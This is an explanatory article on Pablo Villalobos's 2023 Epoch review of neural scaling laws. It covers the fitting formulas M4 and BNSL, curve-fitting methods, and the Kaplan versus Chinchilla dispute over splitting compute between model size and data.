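# Pablo Villalobos's 2023 Epoch Review of Neural Scaling Laws

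## What is the review, and what does it say?

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers find them by training a series of increasingly large networks, measuring how well each one performs and fitting a curve to the results. If the curve holds for larger networks, researchers can use it to estimate how well a much larger one would perform before anyone builds it. Companies planning training runs and people who forecast AI progress want such estimates.

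Pablo Villalobos wrote *Scaling laws literature review* (2023) at Epoch, now Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He gathered the published scaling-law formulas into a table, summarised the papers behind them and drew two main conclusions. One is about which formulas fit best, and the other is that no simple formula predicts how well a network will do on a task unlike the one it trained on.

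### Loss, scale and power laws

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Its loss (L) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss over a test text is the cross-entropy per token, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) would have a loss of about 10.8. Outside language, researchers often use a cruder measure, such as the share of images that a model labels wrongly.

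Scale has three components. One is the number of parameters (N), the values inside the network that training adjusts. Kaplan and colleagues' models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.

For a language model, the amount of training data (D) is measured in tokens. Kaplan's team varied it from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, gives about 12.5 trillion. Token counts depend somewhat on how each developer chooses to split up text. The Motif 3 data would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other schemes its developers compared.

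Training compute (C) is the number of single arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the whole training run. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it with a simple count. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network processes a token, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, bringing the total to 6N per token, or 6ND for a run that goes through its data once. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of AI training, still uses a similar approximation, adjusted for newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token. By the 6ND formula, training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run as of July 2026, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some four million times as many.

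In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed power, so that each doubling of the second multiplies the first by the same factor. For models with plenty of data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The 0.076 is the scaling exponent. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters, 2.25 for two billion, and 2.14 for four billion. Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Ten doublings make the model about a thousand times larger and reduce the loss to 59% of its original value. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, these points lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.076. Kaplan's team pointed out that the large constant in the formula has no deeper meaning, because it depends on the vocabulary and on how the text was split into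 tokens.

### The three regions of a learning curve

The graph at the head of the review comes from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 study by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They studied how error falls as the training data grows. In each of four fields (translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition), they split a large training set into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before. The largest piece was typically a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. For each piece, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on held-out data. The work used about 50 years of GPU time.

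In every field, the error followed a power law over a wide range, but the exponents differed widely. The last column below, calculated from the exponent alone, shows how much more data it would take to halve the error if the power law continued to hold. For language models, that is far beyond the range the team tested.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent (size) | Data needed to halve the error |
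|---|---|---|---|
| Language, by word | cross-entropy | 0.066–0.070 | 20,000–36,000 times |
| Language, by character | cross-entropy | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | wrong first choice | 0.309 | 9 times |

Better designs did not change the exponent. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had almost exactly the same one, and changing the training algorithm for character models lowered the whole curve by about 5% without changing its slope. The exponent did depend on how performance was measured. On the same image task, it was 0.309 when the model's first choice had to be right and 0.488 when any of its first five could be.

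From these results, Hestness and colleagues sketched a full learning curve with three regions. The first is the small data region, where the model has seen too little data to do better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the loss stayed near 6.9 with fewer than about 25 images per category. That is the natural logarithm of 1,000, the loss expected from blind guessing. The second is the power-law region, the straight line. The third is a plateau at the irreducible loss (E), the error that remains however much data or model size increases. Some of this error comes from the task itself, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, and some comes from faults such as wrongly labelled examples.

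There was much less evidence for the plateau than for the other two regions. Hestness and colleagues had observed it only in toy problems. Kaplan and colleagues worked at larger scale and saw no sign of flattening, though they argued that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

A curve can also flatten because the model is too small. In the Baidu speech tests, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger networks kept improving. So a flat stretch in one model's curve doesn't show that the irreducible loss is near. Distinguishing the two cases requires a formula that includes model size as well as data.

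### The document

Villalobos published the review on Epoch's website on 26 January 2023. A link to it appeared the next day on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks, and drew 36 points and one comment, according to the forum's list of posts on *scaling laws*. The review is short, listed there as a four-minute read. Its page has an overview of the field, the takeaways and a bibliography, and links to a table of the known scaling laws for different tasks and architectures and to summaries of the papers.

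Villalobos wanted it to be "a comprehensive and up-to-date resource" that would make the state of knowledge easier to find. He left out work from before 2015. A later paper qualified if it made at least one of four kinds of contribution:

- it reported scaling laws from experiments;
- it proposed a better formula or a better way of fitting one;
- it offered a theory of why performance scales as it does;
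- it connected scaling to lower-level properties of models.

The bibliography has 28 works, although its numbering stops at 27 because one entry appears inside another. By the dates given, 22 of them are from 2021 and 2022, so the review mostly covers work from those two years. The 2015 cut-off made little difference to the list, since nothing on it dates from 2015 or 2016. The one older entry, a 1992 physics paper on learning from examples, is included to show that the subject has a history. The text focuses mostly on language and images, but the list also includes work on speech, machine translation, recommendation systems and board games.

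The review is Villalobos's own selection of papers. He gives his selection criteria but doesn't describe a search procedure, such as databases or search terms, or say how many papers he read and rejected, so readers can't check how comprehensive the selection is. He also doesn't pool the results as a statistical meta-analysis would, so there is no average exponent for, say, language models with a margin of error. The review offers almost no guidance on how to fit a scaling law, such as how many models to train or how to estimate the constants. These omissions are not unusual for a literature guide, but they mean that the takeaways rest on Villalobos's reading of the papers. His wording is suitably modest. He writes of what "seem to be the best options right now" and of the most convincing analyses he has found "so far".

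### How the review tells the history of the field

Earlier theorists often predicted that loss would fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 1 or 1/2, but measured exponents are usually smaller than 1/2.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) explains the theoretical values with the example of a biased coin. After n tosses, an estimate of the coin's bias is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If the loss is proportional to that error, its exponent is 1/2. Many losses grow with the square of a small error, which makes the exponent 1. The same reasoning covers virtually any model with a fixed number of parameters and more data than parameters, so an exponent of 0.07 suggests a different cause. Quadrupling the data halves the error when the exponent is 1/2, but reduces it by only about 9% when the exponent is 0.07.

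Villalobos writes that the modern study of scaling "arguably started" with the 2017 Baidu paper by Hestness and colleagues. He is right to hedge, because they cite a 2001 experiment on a billion words of text that seems to show a power law, and they claim only to be the first to cover many fields at once.

The review next covers a sequel by Baidu researchers, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019). They set target error rates for five tasks, 1.4 to 3.9 times better than the best results at the time, and used the fitted curves to calculate how much data those targets would require. The increase ranged from 33 times more data for speech recognition to 971 times more for character-level language models, with models 6.6 to 456 times larger. They estimated that this training would take decades to centuries on the hardware of the time. This early use of a scaling law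 as a forecast shows that when the exponent is small, a modest gain in accuracy requires far more data and computation.

Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues took the next step, in a paper first posted in December 2019, by putting model size and data into one formula:

L = AN⁻ᵃ + BD⁻ᵇ + E

A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results. The term with N is the loss due to the model being too small, the term with D is the loss due to training on too little data, and E is the irreducible loss. If D grows while N stays fixed, the D term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches AN⁻ᵃ + E, as it did for the small speech networks. Villalobos reports that the formula accurately reproduced the measured errors across combinations of N and D.

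Research on scaling laws then broadened in 2020 and 2021. Tom Henighan and colleagues found scaling laws for more tasks and architectures, and Kaplan and colleagues tested them at much larger scales. Three groups, led by Danny Hernandez, Hiroaki Mikami and Samira Abnar, studied transfer, where a model trains on one task and then performs another.

Other researchers tried to explain the exponents theoretically. Hutter built a toy learner that memorises what it has seen and errs only on new items. If there are infinitely many items and the frequency of the i-th most common is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the error falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent α/(1+α). An α of 0.1 gives an exponent of about 0.09, which is in the range measured for language. In the same model, other distributions give an exponent of 1, and a finite number of equally common items gives no power law, so small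 exponents depend on how the data is distributed.

Villalobos is most convinced by an explanation from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan and from Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, who tie the exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which examples vary. The exponent gets smaller as the dimension grows. Halving the width of a grid's cells takes twice as many cells along a line, four times as many on a square and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions, so a model that has to cover a high-dimensional space gains little accuracy from each extra parameter.

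The account ends with the surprises of 2022, which suggested to Villalobos that the laws were less universal than people had expected. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that Kaplan's laws were a poor guide to allocating a compute budget. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed that on some tasks loss can fall exponentially with the amount of data, faster than any power law. Yi Tay and colleagues greatly improved performance on downstream tasks with a little extra training towards a different objective. Ethan Caballero and colleagues found that it is hard to predict from small-scale results where a curve will bend.

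### The two takeaways

Villalobos says that test loss scales predictably for a wide range of architectures and tasks, as long as the model is tested on what it was trained for. As parameters, data or compute grow, the loss starts at the level of guessing, falls along a power law and then levels off at the irreducible loss. Architecture and training settings matter relatively little, with some exceptions such as the learning rate schedule, which sets how the size of the model's updates changes during training. The sum AN⁻ᵃ + BD⁻ᵇ describes the loss well in the power-law region but fails at the transitions on either side of it. For those transitions he recommends a more flexible formula, either M4 or BNSL, though BNSL has significantly more parameters to fit.

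Villalobos concludes that there is no simple universal law for transfer between tasks. Loss on the training (upstream) task predicts performance on a later (downstream) task reasonably well when the two are similar, but not when they are very different. In that case, details of architecture and training settings, which otherwise hardly matter, become important. He grants that the slogan "scale is all you need" seems "mostly true for direct training", but he doesn't extend this to transfer. A forecaster with a good curve for a model's loss on web text therefore still needs separate evidence about how that model will do on, say, medical diagnosis.

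## Which formulas does it recommend, and how are they fitted?

Villalobos prints four formulas. The simplest describes how loss falls as the amount of training data grows:

L = BD⁻ᵇ + E

B sets the height of the curve, b is the scaling exponent and E is the irreducible loss. Only the reducible part of the total loss L, L − E, follows a power law, so on log-log axes the curve for L flattens as L nears E. Fitting a straight line to L therefore gives too small an exponent.

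As D shrinks towards zero, the formula's predicted loss rises without limit instead of levelling off at the loss from guessing.

### Adding model size

The joint formula, L = AN⁻ᵃ + BD⁻ᵇ + E, adds a second power law for the number of parameters. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, derived it from experiments in which the error levelled off when only the model or only the data grew. They presented it as a good approximation, not as the true relationship.

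Their experiment covered six image datasets and three text datasets. For each dataset, they trained a network at several widths, with parameter counts a factor of four apart, on subsets of the data, each half the size of the one before. This gave 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size per dataset. On ImageNet, they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the standard network's parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images, and then predicted the error of larger combinations. The predictions differed from the measurements by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In a similar test on text from Wikipedia, the average difference was 0.5% and the standard deviation was 1.7%.

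The formula behind these results was not quite the one that Villalobos quotes. To give the sum a ceiling, Rosenfeld's team put it inside another expression. If S is the sum and I is the error from random guessing, their prediction comes to

error = I × S / √(S² + η²)

where η is a fitted constant that marks where guessing gives way to learning. When S is much larger than η, the error stays close to I. When S is much smaller, the error is roughly S multiplied by a constant, which is the plain sum again. Villalobos credits the plain sum with reproducing the measured errors, but the published accuracy figures belong to this capped version.

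### M4

M4 includes the ceiling in a different way. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) named it M4 in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* because they compared it with three older formulas: a pure power law (M1), a power law plus E (M2) and a variant from translation research (M3).

M4 starts from a formula that treats the loss L as a weighted average of the guessing loss I and the irreducible loss E, with weights r/(1 + r) on I and 1/(1 + r) on E. Here r is a power law that falls from very large values toward zero as scale grows, so the loss moves from near I to near E. Rearranging the average gives (L − E)/(I − L) = r. Raising the denominator to a power α, which is fitted along with the other constants, gives M4. When α is 0, the denominator equals 1 and M4 becomes M2, so M4 can reproduce any curve that M2 can.

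Villalobos prints it as

(L − E)/(I − L)^α = AN⁻ᵃ + BD⁻ᵇ

For most values of α, L has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for the value that satisfies the equation. When α = 1, the equation can be solved directly. For example, if E is 2, I is 10 and r is the right-hand side, then L = (2 + 10r)/(1 + r). For small r this is close to 2 + 8r, an ordinary power law plus a constant.

| r | M4 | Plain power law, 2 + 8r |
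|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 0.05 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 2.73 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 9.92 | 802.00 |

The choice of formula hardly matters for someone who works only with large, well-trained models (the top rows), but it does when some runs are so small that they barely beat guessing, because those runs would distort the constants of a plain power law.

In the M4 paper that Villalobos cites, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues always had a single quantity on the right-hand side, the amount of training data. They trained models of several sizes but fitted a separate curve to each. The version with both N and D, which puts Rosenfeld's sum on the right-hand side instead, does not come from that paper. It is a natural step, but the paper has no evidence on how well it works.

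### BNSL

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, took their idea from astrophysics, where smoothly broken power laws are common. With one break, the formula is

L = E + bD^(−c₀) × [1 + (D/d₁)^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Here b is a height, not an exponent, and c₀ is the exponent of the first segment. The break adds three constants: d₁ is the amount of data at which it happens, c₁ is the change in the exponent, and f₁ sets how gradual the change is. Far below d₁, the square bracket is close to 1, so the exponent is c₀. Far above d₁, the bracket is close to a power law with exponent c₁, so the overall exponent is c₀ + c₁. If c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is 0.2, doubling the data removes about 7% of the reducible loss before the break and 19% after it. Each further break multiplies the term by another bracket with three more constants.

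The curve starts at the guessing loss if c₀ is 0 and b is I − E. If f₁ is also 1/c₁, the curve is exactly the one-variable M4 with α = 1. Unlike M4, BNSL can also make the loss rise after a break, if c₁ is negative enough. This happens in double descent, where performance gets worse with scale before it improves again.

| Formula | Inputs | Constants to fit, if I is known | Levels off at guessing? |
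|---|---|---|---|
| Power law plus E | D | 3 | no |
| Rosenfeld's plain sum | N and D | 5 | no |
| M4 as tested in 2022 | D | 4 | yes |
| M4 as the review prints it | N and D | 6 | yes |
| BNSL with n breaks | D | 3 + 3n | yes, if one break serves for this |

### How the two teams compared formulas

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts loss at larger scales, since several curves can fit the same points about equally well. They used 92 learning curves: 72 from image classification, 5 from translation, 5 from language modelling and 10 from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. They fitted each formula to the lower half of the data range and predicted the upper half. They measured error as the root mean square difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses, so 0.01 means an error of about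 1%.

M4 had the lowest error on more than 70% of the image tasks and on four of the five translation tasks. It was about level with M2 in language modelling, where both had errors below 0.2%, and with M3 on BIG-Bench. The extra constant α was important for images, as fixing it at 1 multiplied the error by 1.6 to 4.4 on the six ImageNet curves checked.

Caballero and colleagues then ran BNSL on the same benchmark, using the M4 team's figures for the older formulas. BNSL had the lowest error on 69% of the image tasks, against 14% for M4, and on 75% of the 20 language tasks. M4 had the lowest error on only one language task, where it tied with M2.

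The share of tasks won doesn't measure the margin. For a language model with about a billion parameters, BNSL's error was 0.10% and M4's was 0.13%, a difference too small to matter to most forecasters. For one network tested on ImageNet, BNSL's error was 0.7% and M4's was 3.1%. BNSL also did badly on some tasks. On one set of photographs, its error was about 0.20 on the logarithmic measure, compared with 0.135 for a pure power law.

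The benchmark also doesn't match how Villalobos uses it. He recommends M4 and BNSL for loss on the task a model trains on, but 82 of the 92 curves measure performance on a downstream task. BNSL had the lowest error on eight of the other ten, which supports his advice, but ten curves is a small sample, and each translation test had only one held-out point.

The predictions didn't have to extend far either, since going from the lower half of a range to the upper half is at most a doubling. Caballero and colleagues do show curves that extend more than ten times beyond the fitted points, and in one case more than 100,000 times. For some of these, they chose tasks where results varied so little between runs that seven points were enough.

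Both teams were testing their own formula. The shared benchmark limits how much this can affect the results, but someone fitting BNSL still has to choose how many breaks to allow and whether to discard the smallest runs. Caballero and colleagues suggest making both choices by holding out the largest of the points available for fitting and seeing which options predict them best. This is sensible, but it leaves less data for fitting, and a BNSL with one break already has six constants. With enough breaks, BNSL can fit any smooth curve in one variable, so a close fit is weak evidence for the formula.

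BNSL's main limitation is that it can describe a sharp break once the fitted data has reached it, but cannot predict one further on. More data from before the break would not remove this limitation. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The curve steepened at around 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of it only when the fitted points included datasets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed points from 415 upwards.

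### Fitting a formula, step by step

The constants in any of these formulas depend on how researchers fit them, which papers often don't describe. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which gave a quantified law. Only 28 described their curve fitting, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or saved models. Readers therefore probably could not recompute many of the published constants in a table like the one Villalobos compiled.

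Li and colleagues found that papers reporting the number of data points in their fits used anywhere from 4 to several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. How much the training runs vary in tokens per parameter also matters. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, and the joint formula becomes AN⁻ᵃ + B(20N)⁻ᵇ + E, with two power laws in the same variable. If a and b are also close, many different pairs of A and B give almost the same curve. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that when the ratio is fixed like this, the condition number, a measure of how badly noise can disturb the fitted constants, grows at least in proportion to 1/(a − b)². The fit may still work for larger models at 20 tokens per parameter, but it is unreliable at 200.

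*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) summarises advice on fitting scaling laws with a limited budget from *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024). They found that including losses from partway through training made fits much more accurate, and that models close in size to the target usually gave the best estimates. But results vary with the network's random starting state, so several small models can be more useful than one large one.

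A loss measured partway through a training run is often higher than a shorter run would have reached, because many runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the loss. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, excluded such measurements from three of their four experiments for this reason. Instead, they branched off from one long run at several points and lowered the learning rate on each branch, which gave them several final losses for little extra computation.

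The parameter count N may or may not include the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and this choice explains part of the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams. Li and colleagues found that 15 papers didn't explain how they counted parameters or training compute. They also warn that the 6ND estimate of training compute may be inaccurate for models that process very long texts, because the compute per token then depends on the length of the text.

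The researcher then needs an objective, a number that measures how badly a set of constants fits. If the objective adds up squared differences between logarithms, a 1% error counts equally at high and low loss, but one bad run can still dominate the total because squaring magnifies large errors. Bryant and Liu used the Huber loss, which is half the square of the error up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. With their threshold of 0.05, an error of 0.20 adds 0.009 to the total instead of 0.020.

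Fitting adjusts the constants from some starting values to minimise the objective, and it can settle on a poor solution if those values are badly chosen. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) fits a power law plus E to six runs. It first ignores E and fits a straight line on log-log axes, which needs no starting values. The slope and height of that line then become the starting values for a second fit that also adjusts E. The final curve passes within about 0.015 of all six losses, though a curve with three adjustable constants is likely to fit six points closely. For BNSL, Caballero and colleagues first tried a grid of possible values and started from the best. Bryant and Liu used 30 random starting points for most formulas and kept the best result.

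To check the fit, the researcher predicts the largest runs from the smaller ones. In one example of why this matters, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and found that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the curve almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave better predictions for one to two billion examples. Halving the reducible error takes 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24, but less than 6 times as much with 0.40. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law remains accurate.

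The last step is to estimate the uncertainty. A common method is the bootstrap, which refits the formula a few hundred times, each time on a new set of runs drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. The spread of the results shows how precisely the data determine each constant. This also helps guard against false precision. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that Hoffmann's team would have needed over 600,000 experiments to get confidence intervals as narrow as those it published.

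However, the bootstrap does not account for the formula itself being wrong, so Bryant and Liu recommend a second method for predictions. They sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the smallest 40%, record the errors on the rest, then raise the cut-off by 5 percentage points and repeat. The range of those errors becomes the margin around a new prediction. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) instead replaces the single best curve from M4 or BNSL with a probability distribution over possible continuations.

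### Does the recommendation still stand?

For models that see each piece of data once, M4 with both N and D still looks like a reasonable choice, though its advantage over Rosenfeld's plain sum is probably small. For repeated data, it needs another term. The best evidence comes from Bryant and Liu, who work at the company Arena Physica. In May 2026 they published this formula, written here with the same letters as above:

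L = E + (I − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = AN⁻ᵃ + BT⁻ᵇ + GNᵍD⁻ᵏ

T is the number of training examples the model sees, counting repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. Rearranging the first line gives (L − E)/(I − L) = h, which is M4 with α = 1. The third term of h is new and accounts for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples at the expense of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. This term grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of distinct data grows, so with a fixed dataset, adding parameters beyond a certain model size makes the loss worse.

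None of the review's formulas separates fresh data from repeats. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains an earlier approach that replaces D with a smaller "effective" amount of data. Each repetition adds less than the one before, so the predicted loss flattens out. But in the experiments for *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss went up when the data was repeated too often. The new formula leaves out that rise too, because its L is the lowest loss reached at any point in training.

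Bryant and Liu tested their formula on nine sets of runs, four of their own and five from published work on language models. They tested each set twice, holding out roughly the top tenth of runs by compute in one test and by amount of data in the other. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the highest-compute runs from Hoffmann's paper, its error was 0.8%, against 2.3% for Rosenfeld's plain sum and 6.7% for both M4 and BNSL.

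The last figure, which looks unfavorable, is not a fair test of the review's advice. Bryant and Liu used one-variable versions of M4 and BNSL, which cannot account for both model size and data. They also fixed M4's α at 1, the setting that did worse in the 2022 image tests.

Their tests of removing parts of their own formula are a better guide. Without the overfitting term, and with no repeated data, the formula is exactly the two-variable M4 with α = 1. Removing that term made predictions only slightly worse on the published language-model runs, most of which repeated no data. On their own runs, which repeated data heavily, it worsened predictions more than any other change. Removing the ceiling at I worsened them only slightly in either case. This agrees with the worked example, since they take 0.05 as an illustrative value of h for large language models, and at r = 0.05 the two columns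 of the table differ by only 0.02.

They too were testing their own formula, and its eight constants are hard to estimate precisely. On Hoffmann's runs, the bootstrap interval for the exponent b was 0.11 to 5.1. At the centre of that dataset, the overfitting term supplied 64% of h, although no run had repeated any data. The formula can therefore predict well even when its terms don't measure the effects they are named after. Its longest-range test used seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the largest fitted run, and it predicted them as well as a nine-constant formula designed for that dataset.

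BNSL's central idea is also still in use, in a simpler form. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites it as a reason to fit loss against compute with the sum of two power laws and a constant. This formula has five constants, one fewer than BNSL with a single break. Under it, each doubling of compute cuts the reducible loss by a smaller percentage than the last, so it can't represent a curve that steepens, as the one for four-digit addition did.

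## Where do the published results disagree?

By the 6ND estimate, a fixed compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Recommendations for how to choose differ between two of the best-known papers in the review, and the difference grows with the budget. Villalobos also cites work that casts doubt on the power law, and work on whether a lower loss improves results on other tasks.

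### How to split compute between model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, which leaves the number of training tokens to grow as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, one should therefore use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. They advised training very large models and stopping well before the models had finished improving.

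Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In the most direct of their three methods, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Models that are too small for their budget lack capacity, and models that are too large train on too few tokens, so loss is lowest at a size in between. This optimal size grew as C^0.49, where C is compute. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.50, ten times the compute means 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, which keeps the ratio constant at about 20 tokens per parameter.

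The 0.46 came from fitting the joint formula, L = AN⁻ᵃ + BD⁻ᵇ + E. At the best split, shifting a little compute from parameters to tokens gains nothing, which is the case when aAN⁻ᵃ = bBD⁻ᵇ. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

best N ∝ C^(b/(a+b))

Let a and b be the exponents for parameters and data in the fitted loss formula. If they are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate, each in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.5. Hoffmann's team estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, which gives an exponent of 0.46 for parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives 0.51.

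Hoffmann's team then tested the advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This was good evidence that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of data they were trained on, though one comparison at one budget can't establish a scaling exponent.

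### Why the two results differ

Villalobos says Hoffmann's team used better hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) and tested at larger scale than Kaplan's team. Hoffmann and colleagues had given much the same explanation. Kaplan's team used a single learning-rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, so the losses they measured partway through it made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

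Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 training runs on two web-text datasets. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up as closely as they could, then corrected one difference at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size after each correction.

| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
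| Original, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The published 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens processed between updates.

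The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the calculation understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. In Kaplan's set-up it lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, so small models had to train for longer than would otherwise have been best. The estimated best number of tokens was therefore too high for small models and grew slowly with compute, so most of each increase in compute went to model size.

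Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of the run moved the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann's team had thought this change very important. The final set-up used no decay and still gave an exponent of about 0.50. Decay lowers the loss, especially at larger scale, but has little effect on the best split of compute between model size and data.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's N leaves out the embedding parameters, which encode the vocabulary and token positions. In models of similar shape, these grow roughly with the cube root of the rest:

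total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

By this formula, embeddings make up about 83% of the total when N is one million, half when N is ten million and 5% when N is one billion. N therefore rises faster than the total as small models get larger. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's fitted loss formula, rewrote it in terms of N, simulated training runs over Kaplan's range of sizes and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

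The two papers differ on how much of the gap comes from counting. Pearce and Song consider it the main cause, while in Porian's experiments it accounts for 38% of the change on one dataset and 48% on the other. They differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted 0.73, while Porian's team started from the higher uncorrected figure. Porian's experiments also used roughly a thousand times as much compute.

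Villalobos's explanation is about half right. Hyperparameters did matter, specifically warmup, batch size and learning rate. But he doesn't mention the counting error, and larger scale wasn't necessary, since Porian's team recovered the 0.50 exponent with models of at most 901 million parameters. Larger scale would have made the problems harder to see, because the last layer and a fixed warmup matter less as models grow.

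### Is equal scaling now settled?

Equal scaling has held up well as an approximation. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ from those given by a standard formula by up to 15.2%. They refit with each set and with a third, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. Adding the same number of parameters to every model did tilt the trend, which fits what Pearce and Song found about embeddings. But they reanalyzed the original runs, so their results can't show whether the ratio holds for other data or newer models.

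In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) argue that the joint formula is wrong to treat the effects of model size N and dataset size D as independent. They raise the sum AN⁻ᵃ + BD⁻ᵇ to a fitted power k before adding the irreducible loss E, so k = 1 gives the original formula. On two large sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own set, the average error for the largest held-out runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On Hoffmann's data, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula brought little improvement.

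Whether the best number of tokens per parameter rises or falls as compute grows depends on the dataset. Videau and colleagues' own runs imply a model-size exponent of about 0.46, which means it rises. On Farseer, a published set of 404 runs, they found that it falls, with an exponent of about 0.55. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports 0.50 on the same Farseer data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* gives a range of 0.46 to 0.80, depending on fitting choices.

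Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the difference between exponents of 0.46 and 0.55 changes the recommended model size by a factor of less than two. The constants in front of the power laws can matter more. One order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data, the old and new formulas recommend token-to-parameter ratios that differ about tenfold.

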